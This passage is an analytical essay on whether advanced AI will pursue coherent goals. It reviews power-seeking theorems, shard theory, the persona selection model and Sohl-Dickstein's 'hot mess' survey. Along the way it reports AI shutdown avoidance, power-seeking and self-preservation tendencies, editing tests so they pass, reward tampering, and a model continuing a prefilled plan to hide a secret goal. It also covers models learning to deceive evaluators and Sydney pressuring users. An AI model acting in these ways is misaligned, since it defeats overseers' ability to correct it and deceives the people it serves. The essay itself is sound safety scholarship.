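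Thorstad made a similar point in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which separates three claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably seek those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would seek them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, Thorstad hopes to be paid every month and would find a large sum of stolen money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about countries. A state may seek power without wiping out its competitors, perhaps because it values the people who live in them at least a little.

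Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost and would therefore be more likely to do so. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so saying that its costs will be low already assumes something about its desires. His answer seems only partly right, because a risk of failure is a cost for almost any goal, and greater ability reduces that risk. But ability would not reduce the cost of harming people for an agent that cared about them, so the argument still depends on whether the AI cares about people.

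### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a version of Bostrom's claim. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, one step at a time. Each state gives a reward, and future rewards count for less according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

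V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from s onward if it acted optimally, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power therefore measures how well an agent could do from a state when its goals are unknown. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being there, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

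Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, a state has at least as much power as another if the paths open from it include a copy of all the paths open from the other. They also proved that, under similar conditions, it tends to be optimal to move toward the larger set of paths. "Most" here means that if the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the state with more options as favor the other.

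Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or go down a corridor to one of three rooms and stay there. It cares about its average reward over a very long time, so only its final state matters. If the four outcomes have different rewards and we shuffle the rewards in every possible way, switching off is best in a quarter of the cases. With 99 rooms, it is best in one case out of a hundred. Turner and colleagues concluded that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would gather resources, leaving less for others.

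Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. One of his objections is that "power" in the theorem means only being in a good position to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power in this sense, and humanity would have no reason to fear it.

He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states that the robot can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, it contains a copy of everything the rooms offer, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. Designers would then have an easy way to keep the robot harmless. But a sensible agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as the same, however many there are. In that case, we can't predict whether the agent will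 avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

Thorstad's most important objection is to the shuffling. Suppose he values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the two numbers, we get a person who would much rather rob her. This does not mean Thorstad could easily have become that person. If we added blackmail and murder to the list, there would be many more criminal versions of him, but he would be no more likely to have become one. In the same way, we learn little about an AI by counting reward functions unless its training could easily have produced any of them.

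Thorstad thinks language models are less likely than simple game-playing agents to end up with disastrous goals, because they know so much about what people value. Stuart Russell once imagined an AI that gives everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model can recognize a terrible plan when someone describes it in a sentence, but much weaker evidence about how an agent behaves after developers have trained it to finish difficult tasks by almost any method that scores well.

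### Agents with random goals

Gallow examined instrumental convergence in a more general setting. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody knows. He treats the strength of her desire for each way the world could turn out as an independent random quantity, with the same average for every world. For any two actions, she is then equally likely to prefer either one.

This does not make all actions equally likely to be her favorite. Sia's expected utility for an action averages her desires over its possible results, and averaging tends to cancel out the extremes. If each desire is drawn from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ, her expected utility for action A has a standard deviation of

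σ × √(Σ P(w | A)²)

where w runs over the possible worlds. For an action with one certain result, this equals σ. For an action with ten equally likely results, it is about 0.32σ. The certain action is more likely to be the best on the menu, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow concludes that Sia will lean toward actions that leave less to chance. He doubts that this favors Bostrom's list, since Sia can't easily foresee what she would do after improving her own mind.

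Gallow found two other tendencies. Sia will usually favor actions that leave her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others, today's prize will be her favorite only one time in ten, so all else being equal she will usually wait. She will also often preserve her desires, because if they changed, she would make choices that she now likes less. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute a version of this last claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

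None of this gives Sia a general reason to stay alive. Suppose she can accept a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires will probably play. Having more choices often goes along with living longer, but in this game she has to risk death to get them.

When critics challenged an earlier draft, Gallow replied that his account of rationality was standard and that they should instead question how he assigned probabilities to desires, and suggest a better way. The challenge is fair, and it applies to Gallow as well as his critics, because developers do not choose an AI's goals at random. Gallow notes that a system trained for a particular task seems more likely to want to do that task than to have any other given desire. He sets this point aside for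 the sake of argument, but it may matter more than anything his model includes.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of Bostrom's claim. He assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and defines its power by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that it could bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the larger set, and will accept some sacrifice or risk to get there. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can get roughly the same outcomes as a dead one by doing nothing.

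Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that in these cases no ranking by power can always predict what the agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a quarter, and each of the others has a chance of one twelfth. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 0.92 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 has 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Both agents want power, but in different forms, so someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't say which position it would choose.

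The forecast becomes stronger as the possible gain approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer would prefer any other position. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt most such agents, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. If future AIs instead face many strong competitors, and grabbing power is dangerous and closes off other good options, he thinks the argument may be of little use for predicting their behavior. An agent may also gain power without taking any from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order.

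An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal can therefore still predict some outcomes, but only if the agent behaves like an expected utility maximizer. She can expect it to take extra options that have no downside, and to want overwhelming power if it has a good chance of getting it with little sacrifice. To predict that it would disempower humanity, she also has to assume that it cares little about what happens to people, which Tarsney does not try to show. Turner and colleagues did not try to show this either, and their theorem concerns optimal agents, not the imperfect ones that training produces.

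### Training for long tasks

A different argument for coherence starts from what developers reward. Suppose an agent needs 200 steps to repair a program, and at each step there is a 1% chance that something, such as a missing file or a misleading error message, will throw it off course. If it never recovers, it will finish about 13% of its jobs (0.99^200). If it notices nine out of ten of these slips and returns to the task, it will finish about 82%.

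Rules of thumb can handle recurring obstacles, but over a long task an agent will also meet many new ones. To succeed, it has to keep track of the intended result, notice when it has drifted and find another way to get there, as the friend did when the road was closed. When developers train an agent on thousands of tasks and reward the successful attempts, they strengthen whatever produces this behavior, whether or not they mean to give the agent goals. They have a commercial reason to continue because, as Tarsney notes, systems that carry out complex plans on their own can replace human labor. AI agents can already finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago.

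Yudkowsky and Soares make an argument of this kind in their book. It has an advantage over the money pump argument because an agent can keep pursuing a task without complete or consistent preferences about everything else. It also does not assume random goals. But the agent may still learn a different goal from the one its developers had in mind. Thorstad describes a simple simulation in which researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them.

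The argument gives good reason to expect task persistence, but a system can persist at a task without having a goal that outlasts it. A chess program is an extreme case. It recovers from unexpected moves and keeps playing to win, but when the game is over it does nothing to arrange another, and it doesn't stop anyone from closing the window. Software can run one copy of a language model to repair a program and another to plan a holiday. Each copy gets its goal mainly from its instructions, and that goal may disappear when the job is done. The observer can forecast the result of each job fairly well but has no basis for forecasting what the copies would do together over ten years.

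This answer is weaker for very long tasks. An agent that runs a company for ten years has a ten-year goal, even if it would stop at the end. The reasoning about instrumental goals applies to any agent while its task lasts, because even an agent fetching milk will fail if someone switches it off on the way home. This causes more trouble with an instruction to maximize a company's profits, which has no natural stopping point, than with fetching milk, which is soon done and worth little effort.

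Training on many kinds of task could also leave an agent with an aim that all of them share, such as getting a high score or pleasing whoever gives the instructions, and that aim would persist after each job ended. Claudius may have had one, if its discounts came from an eagerness to please that it had learned before it ran a shop. We can't tell from the argument from selection whether such aims will be strong enough to matter outside the kinds of situation the agent was trained in. To find out, researchers have to compare what the same system does on many tasks, or look for the aim inside the network.

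## The theoretical case for expecting a messy complex system

Training on long tasks gives a good reason to expect persistent agents, but an agent could persist at each task without pursuing a single aim across all of them. People who expect this kind of AI argue roughly that neural networks are complex systems, and a complex system need not serve one goal as a whole. Training could supply a goal, but on this view it mostly strengthens many separate tendencies, so a capable network will act on different tendencies in different contexts.

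### Neural networks as complex systems

In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, defined a complex system as one with many parts that "interact in a non-simple way". Even someone who knew all the parts and the laws of their interaction would find it hard to predict what the whole will do. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) starts from this definition and cites studies that find signs of complexity in AI systems.

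A system can have many parts without being complex. A box of gas contains about 10^23 particles, but their motions average out, so a simple equation relates its pressure to its temperature. The behavior of army ants does not average out. A hundred of them on the ground walk in circles until they die, while tens of thousands form a colony that hunts together. Dan Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), uses examples like these to explain seven hallmarks of complex systems and argues that neural networks share them. The evidence for this is much better for some hallmarks than for others.

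Neural networks are nonlinear, meaning that their outputs do not change in proportion to their inputs. If every layer only multiplied its inputs by fixed numbers and added the results, ten layers could do no more than one, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six. Developers therefore put a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing every negative number with zero. This makes the network more capable and much harder to break into simpler pieces. It also helps explain why adding a little noise to a photograph of a cat can make a network confident that the photograph shows something else.

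Researchers have also found that neural networks spread their functions over many parts. One feature of an image activates many neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated features. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt adds in *Complex systems are hard to control* (2023) that networks often learn redundant copies of the same function. A colony has similar redundancy, so losing a few foragers barely changes it.

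Emergence is harder to judge. Large language models can add three-digit numbers and translate text although nobody trained them specifically to do so, and smaller models can't. But some of these jumps in ability may come from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose that as models grow, their chance of getting each digit of a four-digit answer right rises gradually from 50% to 90%. Their chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 6% to 66%, which looks like a new ability.

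Hendrycks also cites an experiment in which a network learned to fill in the blanks in tables of letters. On examples it had not trained on, its accuracy stayed near zero for 100,000 training steps and was near 100% by a million. He suggests that this change might be a critical point, like the temperature at which water freezes. However, the rise may have taken several times as long as the flat period before it, so it looks sudden mainly on a graph that gives each tenfold increase in steps the same width.

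Feedback exists, but mostly outside the network. In the networks behind most language models, information passes once from the first layer to the last. A loop forms because the output becomes part of the next input, so one strange sentence can affect everything after it. Feedback of this kind can make a system unpredictable even if its rule is simple. Hendrycks illustrates this with an equation for the size of an animal population:

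x(n+1) = r × x(n) × (1 − x(n))

Here x(n) is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the maximum its environment can support, and r is its growth rate. A small difference between two starting populations dies away if r is 3.2, but if r is 3.8 it soon grows until the two populations are unrelated. Experiments are needed to tell whether small differences grow like this in a language model's text.

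There are also larger loops between a chatbot's users and its developers. Users look for prompts that get around its safeguards, the developers respond, and the users try something else. Steinhardt describes another possible loop, in which AI writing assistants make one style easier to produce than others. That style could take over and be hard to displace once writers and software had adapted to it.

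The comparison between neural networks and complex systems is weakest for self-organization. A network resembles an ant colony in that no engineer decides which neurons will detect whiskers, just as no commander directs the ants. But developers score the network as a whole and adjust its weights to raise the score, and nobody does this to a colony. Hendrycks acknowledges this control from above but still thinks that training largely resembles self-organization. The difference matters a great deal here because a single score for the whole network is the most likely source of a single goal.

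Even the well-documented features do not establish that a network's behavior will be messy. The human brain, one of Hendrycks's main examples of a complex system, has about 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections on average. Yet any spectator could predict that Kasparov would play to win at chess. Showing that a system with complicated parts will lack a steady goal takes a separate argument about goals.

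### Optimizers among dynamical systems

A language model is a dynamical system because each new fragment of text changes the input for the next one. Hägele and colleagues claim that systems that optimize a fixed loss (a score that is lower for better results) have measure zero among all dynamical systems. A system picked at random would therefore have no chance of being an optimizer, just as a dart thrown at a number line has no chance of landing exactly on a whole number.

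We can see why in a small example. Suppose a system has ten possible states, ranked from best to worst, and a rule that gives the next state for each one. There are 10^10 such rules. To count as an optimizer, a rule must stay in the best state and move from every other state to a better one. The second-best state has one better state to move to, the third-best has two, and the worst has nine. So 9!, or 362,880, of the rules are optimizers, about one in 28,000. With twenty states, it is about one in 860 million. Hägele and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models acquire broader abilities, because there are then more states to control.

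They also argue that random variation builds up over many steps unless something corrects it. A robot that drifts about 1 cm randomly left or right with each step will typically be about 10 cm off its line after 100 steps and about a meter off after 10,000. If it removed half of its current error at every step, it would typically be just over 1 cm off however far it walked. AI agents can't always make such corrections, since many real-world actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

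*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* dismisses the measure-zero argument and leaves the reply to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Claude answered that the systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, but language models do both. Developers do not pick systems at random. In the ten-state example, any particular rule is one in ten billion, but a designer who wants it can write it down. The critique adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are already making the considerable effort that Hägele and colleagues say an optimizer requires, because they want systems that solve very difficult problems over long periods.

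Sohl-Dickstein replied that Claude was right, and that this was the point, since almost every interesting property is rare and developers have to work hard for each one. He agreed that smarter models will act more like optimizers of the outcomes they were trained to achieve, and said he was asking what their remaining failures will look like. The companies are working to reduce the total number of errors, but they put no meaningful pressure on how those errors divide into consistent mistakes and random variation.

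This answer gives up much of the original argument. If every useful property is equally rare, we can't use rarity to predict which one training will produce first. Pressure to reduce total error also reduces variation more than Sohl-Dickstein suggests. Suppose variation accounts for 90 units of a model's error and consistent mistakes for 10. Developers who want to halve the total have to remove at least 40 units of variation, even if they eliminate every consistent mistake. This is true whether or not they measure the two separately. Most of the remaining errors could still be random, as he expects, but the model would be much steadier.

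Hägele and colleagues themselves describe a case in which advanced AI would behave like a coherent optimizer. They divide consistent error into two gaps, one between a model's average behavior and what training rewarded, and another between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They expect the first gap and the variation in a model's behavior to shrink toward zero as models become more capable. The second gap does not shrink, because learning better only brings a model closer to what training rewarded. If developers reward the wrong thing, a sufficiently capable AI would pursue it consistently.

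### Drives that depend on context

*The shard theory of human values* (2022), by Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner, offers an account of how training could produce a mind with many goals. Turner's earlier theorem about power concerned optimal agents, while this account concerns agents produced by learning. In their view, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, making them more likely to run again in similar situations, rather than becoming the thing the agent wants.

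Pope and Turner give the example of a small child who tastes juice. The sugar triggers a reward in her brain, which strengthens the computations that were active just before, such as those that make her reach for a juice pouch when she sees one. After many such rewards, she has a drive toward juice that is strong in the kitchen and hardly active at the playground. Pope and Turner call this a shard, a set of computations shaped by similar rewards and activated in certain contexts. As the child learns to plan, the shard begins to influence her plans too, and she may ask to visit the grandmother who keeps juice in the fridge. Other rewards produce shards for friends, praise and winning games.

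A software agent could develop in the same way. Suppose developers reward it whenever its code passes the tests. This might strengthen a habit of reading error messages carefully, a habit of editing the tests so that they pass, and a tendency to please whoever gave the instructions. Its behavior on a new task would then depend on which of these the situation activated, rather than on a single goal of getting reward.

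This is the clearest available account of how training on a single score could leave many goals behind. But it is mainly a theory of human values, and applying it to language models is an extrapolation. It also does not imply that the mess will last. Someone who wants both to drink and to be a good parent may notice the conflict and make a rule never to drink at home. Shards that influence plans will sometimes influence plans about the agent itself, so a capable agent might settle its conflicts and become more coherent, as Grace expects agents with conflicting preferences to do. A shard can also lead an agent to preserve that shard. Someone who loves their family might refuse to try heroin because they expect it would change what they care about.

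### Characters from human text

The other account, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), argues that a network has to model people during pretraining to predict text by and about them. In one example, Linda asks David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model needs some representation of what each of them knows and wants. On this account, pretraining produces something like an author who can write a huge number of characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

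According to Marks and colleagues, Claudius claimed to be human because the network models the Assistant by drawing on characters from its training text, many of whom are human. In another case, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to hide its interest in making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of its training rewarded this goal. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, so the model probably supplied the secret goal that an AI in such a story would have.

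Some of the best evidence for the persona account comes from experiments on generalization. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and it then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. This did not happen when they used the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code explicitly. On the persona account, this is because someone who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is just following instructions. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, began to give the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

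These results count against a simple version of the messy model. If a network were a collection of separate rules, training on code should have changed how it wrote code and little else. The effect spread because the network had learned which traits tend to go together in people. The persona account therefore predicts that a model will be about as coherent as a person, who has a recognizable character and many goals that sometimes conflict. It also allows for a modest amount of training or an unusual prompt to replace one character with a very different one.

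Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that models inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining, and that later training selects among them more than it gives the model a single new goal. He thinks such models could still be dangerous because they might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction.

Marks and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's research blog, are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network could be like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it could be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. Researchers often draw this agent as a tentacled monster (a "shoggoth") wearing a friendly mask. Conversations with the Assistant would look much the same in both cases.

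Both accounts have to explain how an agent with changeable goals could be very capable. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* imagined a powerful AI that picks an objective at random and pursues it. If it kept poor records of the previous day's work, it would probably pick a different objective the next day and undo that work. It would look incompetent despite being able to succeed. Extreme inconsistency therefore limits what an agent can do over a long period. An agent could still change aims between jobs without this limitation, as long as it kept to one aim within each job.

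### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler describes an AI economy that works this way by design. He argues that people who imagine a superintelligent agent conflate a very high level of ability with a single system that uses all of it for its own ends. Companies build AI to perform tasks. One service translates documents, another designs chips and a third tests the designs. Each receives a request, uses limited time and computing power, and delivers a result. Some services develop new services, so AI research itself can speed up. Together they might be able to do anything a superintelligent agent could do, although none of them has goals beyond its task.

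Even large projects would not require a single agent in charge. To build a hospital, people could ask one AI service for several plans, ask others to look for flaws and estimate costs, and then choose a plan themselves. Like the complex-system model, Drexler's picture holds that great ability can come from many parts without a common purpose. But in his picture engineers would deliberately keep the parts separate, while a neural network's functions overlap.

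The main objection to Drexler's argument is economic. The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016 that AIs that act will usually outcompete AIs that only advise, because a person who must approve every step is slow and expensive. Developers have since put great effort into building agents that act on their own, such as Claudius. Drexler's argument shows that a society could get the benefits of very capable AI without building a unified agent, but it gives much less reason to think that competing companies will refrain from building one.

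The services may also have more in common than Drexler envisaged. Many companies now build their products on a few general models, so the translator and the chip designer may be copies of the same network with different instructions. Steinhardt warns that if one copy acquired an unwanted goal, the others would probably have it too, whereas a different kind of AI might act to stop it. He also sees a risk in variety, because competition among AIs with different goals could give the whole collection a tendency that no single AI has.

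### Emergent goals and the inference from messy to safe

Steinhardt thinks that complex systems often acquire goals that nobody gave them. His example is that during parts of the Covid pandemic, society seemed to aim at keeping the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, close to 1. When it was above 1, cases rose and people became careful, which pushed it down. When it was below 1, cases fell and people relaxed, which pushed it back up. Policies that reduced infections therefore also reduced caution, so many of them had surprisingly little effect. Nobody wanted to keep the number near 1, but society returned to it after each disturbance.

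An organization's emergent goal can also conflict with its official one. In some companies, managers win promotion by launching new products, so they launch one, get promoted and abandon it. Steinhardt thinks self-preservation and growth are especially common emergent goals in complex systems, and gives bureaucracies and living things as examples.

These are close to the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom derived for a rational planner. The two models can therefore predict the same danger for different reasons. An optimizer would resist shutdown in order to achieve its goal, while a complex system might resist because of how its parts interact, or because similar systems that didn't resist have disappeared.

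The second route depends on a comparison with organisms and organizations that has gaps. Organisms preserve themselves because those that didn't left no descendants, and bureaucracies do so because their staff want to keep their jobs. Neither explanation applies to a neuron in a network. Steinhardt concedes that neurons are not adaptive agents like ants or firms, but suggests that groups of neurons might be. He gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person produces reasons for giving in to the compulsion and may resist treatment, so that one part of the brain's activity seems to defend itself against the rest.

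Whether anything similar happens in AI systems probably depends on selection. Users and developers keep the assistants they like and retire the others, which favors whatever makes people reluctant to give an assistant up, including flattery. A product line could therefore develop a tendency toward self-preservation even if no model in it plans for its own survival. Steinhardt's examples from language models are weaker. He mentions Sydney, the persona of an early Bing chatbot, which tried to convince one user that the year was 2022 and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Sydney's behavior was persistent within a conversation, but the persona account explains it about as well, by treating Sydney as a character in a melodrama. Steinhardt wrote in 2023 that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in neural networks, but that he expected them to arise.

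A messy AI could also be dangerous without any emergent goal. One commenter beneath *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* proposed separating relative coherence from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could, and absolute coherence is how much it can coordinate at all. An infant has perhaps five possible actions and directs nearly all of them at getting food and sleep. An adult wastes many opportunities but can organize a wedding. The infant may have more relative coherence, but the adult has much more absolute coherence. Absolute coherence matters more to anyone who might be in an AI's way. The commenter compares humanity to an ant colony beside a more capable neighbor, who could endanger the colony just by having some opinion about what to do with the land.

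Another commenter suggested that a capable agent might reasonably leave some of its inconsistencies alone, because removing them takes effort it could use to pursue its goals. An agent far ahead of its rivals could therefore defeat them despite being less coherent than they are. The commenter added that an agent with unlimited aims would have more reason to remove its inconsistencies first, because the effort would help it achieve more later.

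Steinhardt suggests training models to stop pursuing goals after a certain point, hoping they will learn to have limited aims in general. He also recommends starting with high-quality oversight. If the first human evaluators make many mistakes, a model could learn small deceptions that fool them, then get better at deceiving as the evaluators improve, much as bacteria evolve resistance when a patient takes too low a dose of antibiotics. Neither proposal depends on whether the deception would come from one steady goal or from a habit that training happened to reward.

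## Expert judgments of animals, people, organizations and AI models

Sohl-Dickstein thinks people who worry about AI rely too much on long written arguments that nobody can check. He remembers the field of his doctorate, computational neuroscience, as full of clever theories of the brain. Many of them contradicted one another, but experimenters could refute almost none of them because they could record from only a few neurons at a time. He saw a similar problem in debates about AI risk, so in 2023 he tried to test the assumption that a machine will pursue its goals more consistently as it becomes more intelligent, which is part of the usual story about a superintelligence with the wrong goal.

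No agreed measure of intelligence or coherence works for ants, companies and language models alike. Sohl-Dickstein asked scientists for their impressions, reasoning that the story he was testing relied on the same vague concepts.

### How the survey worked

He recruited 14 scientists he knew, all of whom had a PhD or were working toward one and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them drew up varied lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments, 60 entities in all. The respondent who chose the people did not want to name anyone unusually stupid, so the people on the list ranged from about average intelligence upward.

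Five respondents then sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. One of the five had also listed the organisms, so there were 14 respondents in total.

The first group answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" Sohl-Dickstein told them to judge capability, not competence, and to ignore as far as possible how effectively the entity used its intelligence. To try to make the question about coherence less ambiguous, he asked it in three ways: how well the entity's behavior could be explained as an attempt to optimize "a single fixed utility function," how well its behavior fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals," and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior." Respondents were to judge an AI model by how it behaved in use, not during training.

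Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the respondents his hypothesis, and he shuffled the entities separately for each of them. Each respondent ranked the entities on only one quality, so none could adjust one ranking to fit the other.

### The results

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's ranks and plotted intelligence against coherence. Among living creatures, organizations and machine learning models alike, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be considered less coherent by the other group. He published graphs and data, but his text gives no correlation coefficients. One reader described the correlation as strong for living creatures and AI models and moderate for organizations.

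Sohl-Dickstein reported the same pattern for humans, but this result is hard to judge because his graph shows humans together with the animals. If respondents thought people were smarter and less coherent than animals, the graph would slope downward even if the smartest people on the list seemed just as coherent as the other people.

Comparisons between categories are harder to interpret. Respondents rated machine learning models as far less coherent than living creatures of the same judged intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that evolution might explain this, because greater intelligence persists in a species only if animals use it to survive and reproduce. But respondents may not have known how to compare such different things. At least one ranked every organization as more intelligent than every individual human, because organizations are made of humans.

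Sohl-Dickstein concluded that building very advanced AI is unlikely to produce a superhuman agent pursuing the wrong goal, and that people should worry less about that kind of catastrophe. He called the survey a pilot experiment with suggestive results and did not think it was a reason to stop work on aligning AI with human intentions.

### What the respondents were ranking

The five people who ranked intelligence largely agreed, but the six who ranked coherence often disagreed widely. Sohl-Dickstein thought the coherence group might have interpreted the question differently, which is likely because its three versions did not all ask about the same thing.

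Suppose three respondents took the question to be about having a single goal, and ranked an ant 5th for coherence and a large company 55th. The other three took it to be about self-sabotage and ranked both 30th. The average ranks would be 17.5 and 42.5, a large gap even though half the respondents saw no difference. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the trend was larger than his error bars, but error bars cannot show how respondents interpreted the question.

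Commenters in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a discussion of the survey on LessWrong, suspected that the respondents had ranked the entities by how simple they are to describe. One imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The thirsty tree won't pull the lever, but a rat might. The rat is the better example of something that pursues a goal, but the tree may seem more coherent because its behavior is simpler to describe.

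Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a similar possibility, that crows are as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because they are smarter and people understand fewer of their actions. If so, the respondents were partly ranking their own understanding. A commenter offered another explanation, that capable agents have more ways to fail visibly. For example, a person who runs the heater with a window open seems incoherent, but a thermostat that does the same doesn't, because nobody expects it to close the window.

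Someone else suggested that intelligent creatures seem inconsistent because they live in more varied environments. Gwern Branwen replied that amoebas live everywhere humans do and in many other places. He thought humans seem less consistent because they have a wider range of behavior, which they can sustain because it gives them power over their surroundings.

These objections do not make the ranking meaningless. A commenter beneath *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought the respondents were judging relative coherence, in which an infant may surpass an adult. By this standard, Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. Similarly, a student who memorizes the theorems in a textbook can solve more problems than before, but has not connected them with the rest of what she knows. An entity can therefore gain capabilities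 faster than it integrates them. This could plausibly explain how the hot mess theory is true of some entities, but we can't tell from the survey whether respondents had this in mind.

Hägele and colleagues reprinted the survey in 2026 with the coherence ranks reversed and labeled the result "error-incoherence", which respondents had not been asked to judge.

### Small samples and well-known names

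The eleven people who did the ranking all came from one professional circle. Because different people ranked the two qualities, no individual's theory about how they are related could have produced the result, but a shared stereotype could have. If most neuroscientists think that simple animals act on instinct and that people have conflicting motives, two separate groups of them will produce the pattern that Sohl-Dickstein found. A larger survey of similar people would have the same problem.

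The choice of entities may also have created part of the correlation. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a commenter pointed out that people tend to list organizations they have heard of, and that both intelligence and coherence help an organization become known. Suppose there are 400 organizations, half of them intelligent and half coherent, with no connection between the two qualities, so that there are 100 of each combination. If the 100 with neither quality remain obscure, then among the other 300, every organization that isn't intelligent is coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones are. The list would show a negative correlation that does not exist among organizations in general.

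The same could be true of the people and the AI models, since Sohl-Dickstein asked for well-known ones. This explanation is less convincing for the organisms, because coherence is not why organisms such as the oak tree are well known.

### From animals and companies to trained systems

We might not learn much about AI even from an accurate ranking of animals and organizations. One commenter observed that human motivation is a mess partly because hormones constantly alter it, and that people can't easily redesign their evolved bodies. Engineers can retrain an AI system or change its software, and a sufficiently capable system might help them make its behavior more consistent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the trend might break down at some level of intelligence if an entity examined and corrected its own behavior. He suggested that people may already do something like this when they found an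 organization with a mission.

The AI models in the survey are the most relevant group, but they were a poor sample of what came later. They included ResNet-18 and CLIP, which process images. Branwen doubted that anyone could say what ResNet-18 wants or how coherent an agent it is. Sohl-Dickstein's own experience with language models was better evidence. He wrote that when they did something unexpected, it was almost never because they were pursuing some other clear goal. Their mistakes were badly thought out and depended on small details such as the wording of the prompt. This reasonably described chatbots in early 2023, but developers have since done much more to train models to finish long tasks.

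A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argued that developers select for general competence when they choose which systems to build and sell. He defined general competence as intelligence multiplied by coherence. He reasoned that an AI too disorganized to take over the world would also struggle against better organized competitors in the marketplace, and perhaps in training. He thought the classic arguments about AI risk would survive if "general competence" replaced "intelligence" throughout. He also denied that most work on AI risk assumes AI will be less of a mess than people are, and said he was planning for AIs about as messy as humans, at least at first.

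### Can an incoherent agent overpower a weaker one?

Branwen argued that the conclusion would not follow even if the rankings were right, so he considered it a distraction to argue about the respondents or the error bars. In his reconstruction, the argument assumes that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, and concludes that weaker agents are safe because powerful ones are less coherent. He rejects that assumption. He rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's introduction from the point of view of an amoeba, who concludes that humans are too incoherent to threaten amoebas, though people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about them. Branwen also notes that he has broken thermostats that regulated temperature perfectly coherently, and that the US Congress may rank near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that bind everyone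 else.

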